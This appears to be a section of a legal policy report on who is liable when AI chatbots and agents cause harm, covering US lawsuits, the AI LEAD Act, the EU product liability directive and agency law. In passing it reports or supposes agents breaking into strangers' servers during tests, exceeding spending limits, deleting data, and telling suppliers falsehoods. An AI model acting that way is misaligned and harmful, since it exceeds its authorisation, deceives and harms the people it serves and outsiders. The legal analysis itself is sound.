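The third dispute arose from a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI and the alleged gunman in federal court in May 2026. She claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan, and that it should have referred the conversations to a human reviewer. She also cites OpenAI's descriptions of ChatGPT as a product. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

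### Other defences and the answers to them

In all three disputes, a person carried out the final harmful act, and the defendants argue that this act, not the chatbot, caused the harm. In the Raine case, OpenAI says that the boy already had problems and that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and to people he trusted. That evidence could persuade a jury, but jurors might also wonder why the conversations continued after so many warnings. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, notes that many factors influence suicide, so causation has to be argued case by case.

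The plaintiffs answer that a company can be responsible for a human reaction it should have foreseen. Florida law doesn't usually require anyone to prevent the suicide of a person who isn't in their custody. But Conway found a possible duty in *Garcia* because the company had allegedly created a foreseeable risk it could control. The argument is harder to make for a mass shooting, which is a deliberate crime against strangers. In the wholesaler's case, the developer would point to the unlimited access the wholesaler gave the agent. In many states, a jury could then reduce the damages instead of denying them. If it put 30% of the blame on the wholesaler, $150,000 would become $105,000. Whether a developer should foresee what an agent does by itself is a further question of attribution.

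The free speech defence could end many of the chatbot cases if an appeal court accepts it. Calvert argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output, in which case most plaintiffs would have to show unlawful incitement to violence. They could almost never show this against a company that tried to prevent violence. Joshi argues that the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her best answer to the defence is her claim about referring dangerous conversations to a person, because it concerns what OpenAI did with the conversations as well as what ChatGPT said.

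Defendants may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which an online service isn't treated as the publisher of information others provide. Section 230 has protected social media companies from many claims about their users' posts. Joshi argues in the complaint that OpenAI helps create ChatGPT's replies, so they aren't somebody else's information. This seems right for text the model composes, even though the model learned from other people's writing. The defence would be stronger if a chatbot merely copied a passage from a website, and it has little relevance to an agent that deletes a database.

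Social media cases suggest that plaintiffs can sometimes succeed by focusing on design. Courts have disagreed about whether platforms are products, but some have let claims about particular features proceed. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Because the verdict was for negligence, it didn't depend on the platforms being products.

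### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the question by statute. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue under it.

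The bill is less strict than that classification suggests. For a bad design or a missing warning, the plaintiff would have to prove that the developer failed to take "reasonable care", which is the test for negligence. Under a separate provision, a developer would be liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system without that proof. The bill gives courts no precise way to tell the two kinds of claim apart. A company that uses another developer's AI system could be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused it.

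The main section on developers in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) is headed "Developer liability for harm to business or consumer", so a wholesaler that lost its records could expect the bill to protect it. States could keep stronger protections. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, if the victim sued afterwards. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, warns that this could be unfair to companies.

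The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists no later step. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

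## What changes under the European Union's rewritten product liability law?

American courts are still working out whether software is a product, but the European Union has answered that question in legislation. It rewrote its existing law instead of leaving it to the courts or writing a separate one for AI. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability law but keeps its main principle, strict liability for certain kinds of harm. The new directive changes what counts as a product, how long the maker stays responsible and how a victim can prove a claim.

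### When the new rules apply

The new law is a directive, which requires member states to change their own laws. The EU adopted it on 23 October 2024 and gave its 27 members until 9 December 2026 to make the changes. With a few exceptions, they can't make the rules stricter or weaker.

The directive originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 law still covered products placed on the market before that date. Read literally, neither law covered a product placed on the market on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap on 7 May 2026 by changing the directive's wording to "after 8 December 2026".

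Many countries are late in writing the directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. The German Bundestag passed its law in October, according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Other parliaments may also have acted since the summer. Januschewsky reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

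The delay matters because a victim normally can't rely on a directive itself in a claim against a private company. National courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't contradict that law's wording.

An agent's launch date may also be unclear. A product counts as new after a "substantial modification", so a big enough update to an agent released in 2025 would bring it under the new rules, but a series of small monthly updates might not. The 1985 law could therefore govern some claims about older agents for years.

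### Software as a product

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines a product to include software. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the directive, this applies whether the software sits on a device or runs in the cloud. A developer would therefore gain little in Europe by describing its agent as a service.

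The recitals also exclude "information", such as the content of an e-book, so part of the American argument about ideas and expression still applies. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the 1985 law that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive doesn't clearly settle whether a court should treat the same advice from a chatbot as information or as the output of faulty software. An agent that damages files is an easier case, because the harm comes directly from running the software.

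The manufacturer is the company that develops the product or puts its own name on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that a company selling an agent under its own brand is a manufacturer, even if another company built it. The developer of the foundation model can also be liable, as the maker of a component, if a defect in the model made the agent defective. When both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either company, and the two divide the cost between themselves. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative.

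### Responsibility after the sale

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of any ability to learn after sale. The recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. So the manufacturer can't defend itself by arguing that nobody programmed the agent to do what it did. Nor is a warning a sufficient defence if the product is otherwise unsafe.

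The law sets no tolerable error rate, so if an agent damages files in one run out of 10,000, a court has to decide whether the public is entitled to expect better. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly predicts disputes over what "defect" means in complex systems that adapt.

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they released the product. Under Article 11, they cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, provided that these are within their control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates.

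Product liability law deals with updates better than a test before sale can, because the court examines the version that did the damage. Suppose an agent asks permission before overwriting files until an update in June removes that step. If the agent ruins a user's files in July, the manufacturer can't argue that the agent was safe when the user signed up in March. The manufacturer is also responsible for a change to the underlying foundation model if it authorised or consented to that change, and a contract allowing the vendor to update the model automatically would probably count as consent.

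### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This is difficult when the company holds the records and even its engineers can't fully explain what the agent did. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also tell the company to compile new documents or present technical material in an understandable form. Reed Smith calls this a significant change for countries that have traditionally allowed little disclosure.

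Article 10 then requires the court to presume some facts once the claimant has established others.

| What has to be established | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The defect |
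| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for AI, and the recitals mention machine learning as an example of complexity. A claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, or even why it is hard to explain. Suppose the evidence makes a defect about 60% probable, in a country whose courts normally require a high degree of probability. The claimant would lose under the usual standard but would probably win under this rule, unless the company could show that the agent wasn't defective.

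Courts may not apply the rule uniformly. The Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", according to Reed Smith, and it is unclear whether the directive allows this.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was in its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew. Because a company that updates its product still controls it, it probably can't use this defense for a flaw that researchers published a year after launch.

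An agent's developer might argue that no known method could have found the fault in a large language model that led it to damage a particular file. That may be true, but everybody in the industry knows that language models make unpredictable mistakes. If the claimant instead argues that the defect was the failure to copy files before changing them, any competent engineer could have discovered it. As in American design cases, a claimant has a stronger case when the alleged defect is a missing safeguard rather than the model itself.

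Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. Finland will continue to exclude it, so a Finnish victim could win a case that a German one would lose.

### A claim for corrupted photographs

Suppose a retired teacher in Zagreb subscribes to an agent that came onto the market in March 2027. She asks it to rotate and label 20,000 family photographs, and it overwrites all of them with damaged files. She has free online copies of 12,000. A recovery company charges her €1,600 and repairs 7,000 of the remaining 8,000, but the last 1,000 are gone.

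The user sues the company whose name is on the agent. Her instructions, the damaged files and the agent's activity log make the claim plausible, so the court can order the company to disclose its records of the session, its test results and similar complaints from other users.

She then has to show that the agent was unsafe. An agent that mislabelled her cousins would be a poor product but not an unsafe one. Ruining a file while rotating it looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume a defect. The causal link is easy to show, since lost files are what such a defect would typically cause. Her case would be harder if she had asked the agent to delete the worst photographs and it had deleted some good ones, because the company could say that she had asked it to use its judgement.

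The company might argue that she should have backed up everything. A court may reduce compensation for the victim's own fault, and if it found her 20% to blame, she would receive €1,280 of the €1,600. A contract clause limiting the company's liability to a year's fees would have no effect, because Article 15 forbids such limits against an injured person.

She gets nothing for the 12,000 photographs that she can download again for free. Whether she gets anything for the sentimental value of the 1,000 lost ones depends on Croatian law. Legal costs could easily exceed €1,600, so a group action may be more realistic. If the same fault cost 5,000 users €1,600 each, the claims would total €8 million.

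### The same claim with one fact changed

| Change | Does the claim survive under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The files are a company's customer records | No |
| The agent damages nothing but buys a €4,000 ticket by mistake | No |
| The agent uses a free open-source model written by volunteers | Yes, against the company that sells the agent |
| The teacher downloads a volunteer's free agent and runs it herself | Probably not against anyone |
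| A photo shop removes the agent's safeguards before offering it to her | Yes, probably against the shop |

Only natural persons can claim for their losses, so the flower wholesaler whose agent deleted 8,000 customer records could not claim under this directive. Even the teacher could not claim for any photographs that she also used for paid work. She could claim for a ruined laptop that she used both privately and professionally, but legislators made the rule for data stricter than the rule for physical property because they feared too many lawsuits.

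The claim for the €4,000 ticket fails because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, though it does cover losses that follow from a listed harm, such as wages lost after an injury. The directive therefore leaves out one of the most likely kinds of harm from agents that shop or pay. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses. All these victims can still sue under a contract or under national rules on fault, if those allow it.

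The open-source exemption applies to free software supplied outside a commercial activity. It protects volunteers who release a model, but not a company that builds that model into a product and sells it. Software isn't exempt merely because it costs nothing, and a company that takes users' personal data in return may still be covered by the law. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a large company publishes a model for free and hopes to profit indirectly. Some "open" models also have licences that restrict their use, so they may not fit the description of open-source software in the law's recitals.

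A deployer legally becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where product safety law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create or increase a hazard. Letting the agent overwrite originals without asking could qualify, but changing its logo would not. If the original manufacturer had authorised the change, it would be within that company's control, and the teacher could pursue that company as well.

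This test is harder to apply to agents that change as they run. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says the line between expected adaptation and substantial modification is particularly hard to draw for agents under the EU's AI Act. The line probably matters less for liability, because a manufacturer that still controls the software is responsible for a defect in either case.

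### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had planned a second directive for some of the victims whom product liability leaves out. Its proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have helped people and companies bring fault-based claims under national law, for any kind of damage that national law already compensated. It would not have created strict liability. If a defendant refused to disclose evidence that a court had ordered it to produce, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care.

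The other main presumption concerned causation. *New EU liability rules on AI* (McCormick, 2022) explains that it applied only under three conditions. The claimant had to show, or the court had to presume, a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. It had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced what the AI did. The claimant also had to prove that what the AI did caused the loss.

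Suppose the wholesaler is Dutch and can prove that the developer skipped a test the law required. Without the proposal, the wholesaler also has to prove that skipping the test led to the deletion, which may be impossible with a language model. Under the proposal, the court could have presumed this, but only if the test was meant to prevent this kind of loss. The power to order disclosure applied only to high-risk AI systems, and an agent that tidies a customer database probably isn't one.

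The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive. Sasdelli, in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, attributes the decision to disagreement among stakeholders and to calls for simpler digital rules. Parliament's internal market committee considered the proposal "premature and unnecessary", according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The withdrawal became official in October 2025.

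Supporters of withdrawal could reasonably say that the EU should first see how the new product liability rules work. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that one Liberal MEP went further, citing stakeholders who knew of no case that existing law failed to cover. That may be true in principle, since the wholesaler can sue for fault. But the proposal was about proof, and a right to sue doesn't help much if the person suing can't prove the claim.

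Axel Voss, the conservative MEP in charge of the proposal, objected that companies would still face 27 different liability laws. His office argued in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that liability rules add no duties for companies before harm occurs. The Commission had estimated in 2022 that harmonised rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the market, though such forecasts are rough. Voss's point about the 27 laws is sound, but the proposal would have fixed only part of the problem, because it harmonised some rules of proof and left each country to decide which losses to compensate. Countries differ widely on purely financial loss.

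The debate returned after AI companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, repeatedly said in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens in Parliament called that month for new liability rules, which the centre-right Arba Kokalari opposed. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development.

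The product liability directive leaves a gap for harm caused during testing, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A company whose systems an agent enters during a test can't claim under the directive anyway, because only natural persons can. The withdrawn proposal could have made it easier for such a company to prove its case, but the company would still have had to show that the developer was at fault for something the agent did on its own.

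## Who answers in law for what an agent does on its own?

A court can find fault only with a person, human or corporate, whose acts and state of mind it can judge. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't own money, defend a lawsuit or owe anyone a duty. If it does something nobody told it to do, the court has to attribute the act to somebody else. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who staffs a company with agents and no human oversight. The agents might do things that would be crimes or civil wrongs if people did them, but it would be hard to hold the founder liable for them.

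Suppose a restaurant owner uses an agent to order supplies, with a limit of $500 per order, and it places a $3,000 order for truffles with a wholesaler. Whether the restaurant has to pay depends partly on how the court classifies the agent.

### The agent as a tool

The simplest answer is that the agent is a tool, like a telephone, so the owner placed the order by using it. The restaurant then owes $3,000, because the limit was a setting on its own equipment. One advantage of this approach is that the wholesaler doesn't need to know anything about the software. But it is harsh on an owner who set a sensible limit, and it becomes less convincing as agents make more of the choices. It also doesn't settle whose tool the agent is when a user gives the instruction and a developer's computers work out how to carry it out.

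That question decided the appeal in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the leading American case on agents. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the agent's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and won a temporary order in March 2026.

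Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The trial judge found that the agent had the shopper's permission but not Amazon's. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, she relied heavily on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which lets a site shut out another company even if users have given that company their passwords.

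The Ninth Circuit threw out the order on 4 August 2026 without deciding whose permission counts. It held that the shopper, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The statute punishes "whoever" does so, and *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court calling the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That wording alone doesn't clear Perplexity, because "whoever" includes companies. The court cleared Perplexity because of how the product is designed. The agent sends screenshots from the shopper's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click, but only the shopper's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon's claim under a broader California statute failed for the same reason.

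If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers, the shopper could give the same instruction and receive the same goods, but Perplexity's machines would be contacting Amazon. Ropes & Gray think a court might then reach a different result. Developers can plan around this distinction, but it has little to do with who chose the agent's actions. At the hearing in June, one of the judges said that the law was "not really built" to consider AI, according to a news report on the investor site Stockopedia. In the opinion, the judges denied establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways.

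The ruling may also expose shoppers to legal claims. The court worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals merely for using an agent, but said Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who runs the blog, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users. Suing customers would be bad business, though Amazon could close their accounts. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity and left the August ruling in place. The case continues in the trial court.

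### The agent as a representative

People have long acted through employees, brokers and lawyers, and agency law governs the legal consequences. It calls the person who gives the instructions the principal and the representative an "agent", a use of the word much older than the computing one. Acts within a representative's authority bind the principal. That authority can be actual, based on what the principal tells the representative or knowingly lets pass, or apparent, based on what the principal leads outsiders to believe. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by knowingly accepting its benefits.

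If a court applied these rules to the truffles, the result would depend on the facts.

| What happened | Does the restaurant owe $3,000? |
|---|---|
| The owner had let several orders above $500 go through | Probably, because this implies actual authority |
| The owner told the wholesaler that the agent does all the ordering | Probably, because the agent had apparent authority |
| The owner learned of the order and served the truffles anyway | Yes, by ratification |
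| The wholesaler knew about the $500 limit | Probably not |

Applying agency law is fairer than treating the agent as a telephone, because the limit counts if the wholesaler knew of it. But agency law assumes that the representative is someone who can agree to the role and owe duties. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that under the Restatement of Agency, the standard American summary of this law, both sides need the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations.

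If a human buyer exceeded the limit and the restaurant was not bound, the wholesaler could usually sue the buyer for wrongly implying that he had authority. If the buyer is an AI agent, the wholesaler has nobody to sue on that basis. A similar problem affects vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits at work. An employee commits a wrong by breaching a duty, and software has no duties to breach. The CMA's comparison of agents to employees avoids this problem because consumer law places duties directly on the business.

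A human representative must also tell the principal important facts, stay loyal and sometimes ask what an unclear instruction means. Kolt notes that researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows", so it would be hard to tell whether it had disclosed everything it knew. A human representative normally needs the principal's consent to appoint a helper, except in an emergency, but some AI agents create further agents as they work. Agency law therefore transfers fairly well to questions of authority, which depend mainly on what the principal did, but badly to questions about the representative's own conduct.

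### Workday as its customers' agent

Agency law works better when the "agent" is the company behind the software, because a company can owe duties and pay damages, and software cannot. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening tools from Workday, a human resources software company, and all of them turned him down. He sued Workday, alleging discrimination. American discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents, and in *Mobley v. Workday* a federal court allowed him to argue that Workday was the agent of the employers it served.

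*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) says the theory covers what Workday's own AI does, but not screening by criteria that an employer chose. If Workday's tool rates an applicant's skills as "low", Workday may have to answer for the rating. If an employer tells the software to reject everyone without a degree, the employer has to defend that rule. The division is sensible in principle, but an applicant who receives only a rejection can't tell whether Workday's AI or the employer's criteria caused it. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants, which may make the cause harder to trace.

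Mobley's case also doesn't require the court to find a motive in the software. A hiring practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group can be unlawful without any intent to discriminate, unless the employer can justify it. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide, and in June 2026 it ruled that Workday must face claims under California law too, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. On 9 March 2027 it will hear arguments on whether the applicants can sue as a full class.

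### Contracts made by electronic agents

For contracts, American legislatures addressed some of these problems a generation ago. The federal E-SIGN Act lets software help make a binding contract but leaves open when the software's action counts as the user's. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, goes further by letting two electronic agents form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms. The drafters' official comments treat such software as its user's tool, so its acts count as the user's. The drafters also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and not just automatically, and suggested that courts could then adjust how they read the Act.

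The uniform act has a rule on mistakes, but its drafters had human mistakes in mind. Suppose a woman ordering pizzas from an automated website types 100 instead of 10, and the site gives her no chance to correct the error. She can cancel if she tells the pizzeria promptly, follows reasonable instructions about returning the pizzas and hasn't benefited from them. If her AI agent orders 100, the rule doesn't apply on a literal reading, because it covers an error made by "the individual". Even if a court read the rule more broadly, most shops offer a chance to correct errors on a confirmation page, which the agent would click through.

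She would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually helps only if the other side caused the error or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A pizzeria might well suspect a mistake in an order for 100 pizzas to a small flat, but it would have much less reason to suspect one in an order for 14.

Another part of the rule may be more useful to businesses. If two parties agree on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, that party need not be bound by a mistake the other would have caught by following it. The restaurant and the wholesaler could agree that any order above $500 needs a code from the owner. If the wholesaler shipped the truffles without asking for the code, the restaurant could refuse to pay.

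### Acts that require intent or knowledge

Attribution is much harder when a crime or civil wrong requires a state of mind. Suppose the restaurant's agent, while negotiating for credit, falsely tells the wholesaler that a bank has just approved a large loan. To prove fraud, the wholesaler generally has to show that somebody knew the statement was false, or didn't care whether it was true, and meant the wholesaler to rely on it. If a human manager had written the message, the restaurant would probably be liable for the manager's fraud. But the owner knew nothing about the agent's message, and courts have no settled way of finding knowledge in software. The wholesaler may still be able to sue for carelessness, the ground on which Air Canada lost the case over its chatbot.

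If the owner had told the agent to lie, there would be no gap in the law, because someone who deliberately commits a crime through an innocent instrument is as guilty as someone who does it by hand. The gap exists when nobody intended the harm. For example, an AI company might test an agent in what its staff believe is a sealed simulation, and the agent might break into a stranger's server, much as agents did in the summer of 2026. The anti-hacking statute requires intentional access by a person. The staff didn't intend the access and the agent is not a person, so possibly nobody has committed the offence.

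One solution is to ask what the programmer knew. Singapore's highest court did this in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after a fault led trading programs to swap cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine, which ran the exchange, argued that the trades were void because B2C2 must have known they were a mistake. The court considered what B2C2's programmer had known, because his program was deterministic and could do only what he had set it to do. He had not known of any mistake, so the trades stood. This method fits a language model poorly, because nobody writes its decisions in advance.

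Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, legal scholars whom Kolt cites, suggest that courts could ascribe intentions to AI agents and judge them by objective standards. A court could then treat the false message about the loan as a lie because a person who wrote it would have been lying. That seems reasonable when the restaurant only has to pay compensation, but it is hard to justify sending the owner to prison when nobody had a guilty mind. Recklessness is a narrower basis for liability, since an owner who has already caught the agent lying to suppliers and keeps using it can't plausibly plead ignorance the next time.

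### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, a 2025 law that took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. It doesn't create a new duty or determine which defendant should pay.

Suppose a landlord in Sacramento tells an agent to cut a building's running costs. The agent cancels the contract for inspecting the boilers, and carbon monoxide poisons a tenant. The law bars both the landlord and the agent's developer from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. But the developer may still make nearly the same argument by saying it couldn't have foreseen that a request to save money would lead to this harm.

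The strength of a developer's defence that the harm was unforeseeable depends on how the court describes the danger. In negligence, the kind of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens. Any developer could predict that an agent told to save money might cancel something important, even if few people would have predicted the exact chain of events.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes relaxing the foreseeability test when an autonomous agent injures somebody. American courts consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty, whether it was careless, and whether the harm was closely enough connected to the carelessness. A judge usually decides the question of duty, and a ruling that there was none ends the case before a jury hears it. The article would replace detailed inquiries into foreseeability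 at the duty stage with clear rules that favour plaintiffs, and leave the other two questions to be decided on the facts of each case. A tenant injured after an agent cancelled a safety inspection, for example, would still have to prove that a careful developer would have made the agent ask first.

The article justifies its proposal on the grounds that agents are opaque because developers chose accuracy and efficiency over interpretability. This overstates how much choice developers have, since nobody knows how to build an equally capable model whose decisions engineers can fully trace. But developers choose to release such models and decide what the models may do without asking, which seems reason enough to impose a duty. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help a business that lost money.

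### When each company controls one part

The tenant may face three defendants: the company that trained the foundation model, the company that built the agent, and the landlord, who gave the agent access to the building's contracts. AB 316 stops them from blaming the AI, but they can still blame each other.

Suppose a jury awards $200,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $300,000 for pain and suffering. It assigns 50% of the fault to the agent's developer, 30% to the landlord and 20% to the model's developer. If the agent's developer is bankrupt, the tenant can still collect the whole $200,000 from the other two, because California makes negligent defendants jointly liable for economic losses. For pain and suffering, each defendant owes only its own share, so the tenant collects only $150,000 of the $300,000. The more companies are involved, the more likely it is that one of them can't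 pay.

The companies will often have divided the risk by contract. Frankfurt Kurnit expects vendors to disclaim liability and require customers to keep a human in the loop. The agent's developer could then argue that the landlord should have checked the agent's work, even if the developer had advertised the agent as a way to avoid checking. Such a contract doesn't bind the tenant, but it can determine which company ultimately bears the loss.

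Developers that steer shopping agents towards their partners also control part of what those agents do. Christina Lee, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, calls these developers "shadow principals". Agency law has no category for them, so Lee would adapt its duties of loyalty to cover them. Maarten Herbosch thinks smaller changes to liability law are enough. He would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, and he compares the difficulty of proving what caused a harm to problems courts already handle in medical malpractice cases.

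### Supervising agents, or building them differently

A principal who can't easily sue a representative can still try to control one. Kolt doubts that the usual methods work on AI agents. Employers motivate people with bonuses and the threat of dismissal, but software doesn't respond to either as a person would. Agents are also hard to monitor because they work quickly and at scale, and make decisions that nobody can interpret. If an agent places 5,000 orders a day and a manager needs one minute to check each, checking a day's orders takes about 83 hours. Kolt concludes that governing agents requires new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to make their activity visible and rules on who is liable for it.

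Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more optimistic. They would use agency law to list the harms that engineers should prevent. Much online commerce runs through application programming interfaces (APIs), which limit the operations one program can request from another. If the wholesaler's API rejects any order above $500 from the restaurant's agent, the truffle order fails and no dispute arises over the agent's authority to place it. Desai and Riedl would also train models to follow something like a duty of loyalty, which they find missing from current computer science, and have agents explain their plans before acting.

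This is the better approach for limits that somebody can state in advance, and it costs less than a lawsuit. But an agent that clicks through web pages as a person would, as Perplexity's does, doesn't need a special API. An agent's explanation of its plan may also leave out the real reason for its choice, as with language models that refuse credit. Engineering can reduce the number of disputes over attribution, but it doesn't settle the ones that remain, because somebody still has to pay when a safeguard fails.

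Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors propose giving AI agents legal duties of their own. According to The Regulatory Review, they want agents in high-stakes settings to refuse illegal actions even when breaking the law would help their principals, unlike "AI henchmen", which serve their principals regardless of the law. The agent would be a "legal actor", with obligations but not necessarily any rights. If an agent had a duty not to deceive, a court could find that it had breached the duty and hold the restaurant using it responsible, as it would for an employee, which would fill the gap in vicarious liability.

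The agent still couldn't pay damages or fear punishment, so the practical burden would fall on whoever builds or uses it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) raises the technical objection that developers train these systems instead of writing them line by line, and can't reduce their behaviour to fixed rules. O'Keefe and his co-authors don't rely on fixed rules, because they expect agents to read and reason about ordinary legal texts. But an agent that can explain a law correctly may still break it, and a developer would need evidence that it obeys even when obeying makes its task harder. Companies might also use the agent's duty to deflect blame from themselves, so a legislature that adopted the idea would need something like AB 316 alongside it.

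An agent could obey every law and still cause harm, because legislators wrote those laws for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when humans take them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. A diner who reserves tables at three restaurants and cancels two that afternoon is a minor nuisance. If agents did the same for every diner in a city, they would break no law, but two-thirds of reservations would be cancelled that afternoon.

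## Which dangers of advanced AI do existing regimes miss?

Some harms from AI break no law, and others break a law that nobody can enforce in practice. Both are coverage gaps, and the second kind is easy to overlook. American negligence law covers almost anything a company does, but it has no inspectors and provides remedies only after harm. The table therefore shows whether all five parts of a regime exist for each of six dangers under American law, leaving aside statutes written for AI.

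| Danger | Scope term | Duty | Check | Responsible party | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful models used inside the developer | Rarely applies before a sale | Reasonable care | None | The developer | Damages after harm |
| General models with no declared use | Often turns on a declared use | Mainly not to mislead | None for what the model can do | Developer and user can each blame the other | Penalties for deception or misuse |
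| Harm to outsiders | Negligence and anti-hacking law | Weak for purely financial loss | None beforehand | The developer, if the victim can prove fault | Damages |
| Harm larger than the company can pay for | Liability law | Reasonable care | None | The developer, up to what it owns | Ends at bankruptcy |
| Many agents interacting | Only in a few markets | Covers each firm's own agents | Trading halts on stock exchanges | Nobody for the combined effect | Usually none |
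| Near misses | None | None for the developer | Voluntary reviews | Nobody | None |

### Models used before anyone buys them

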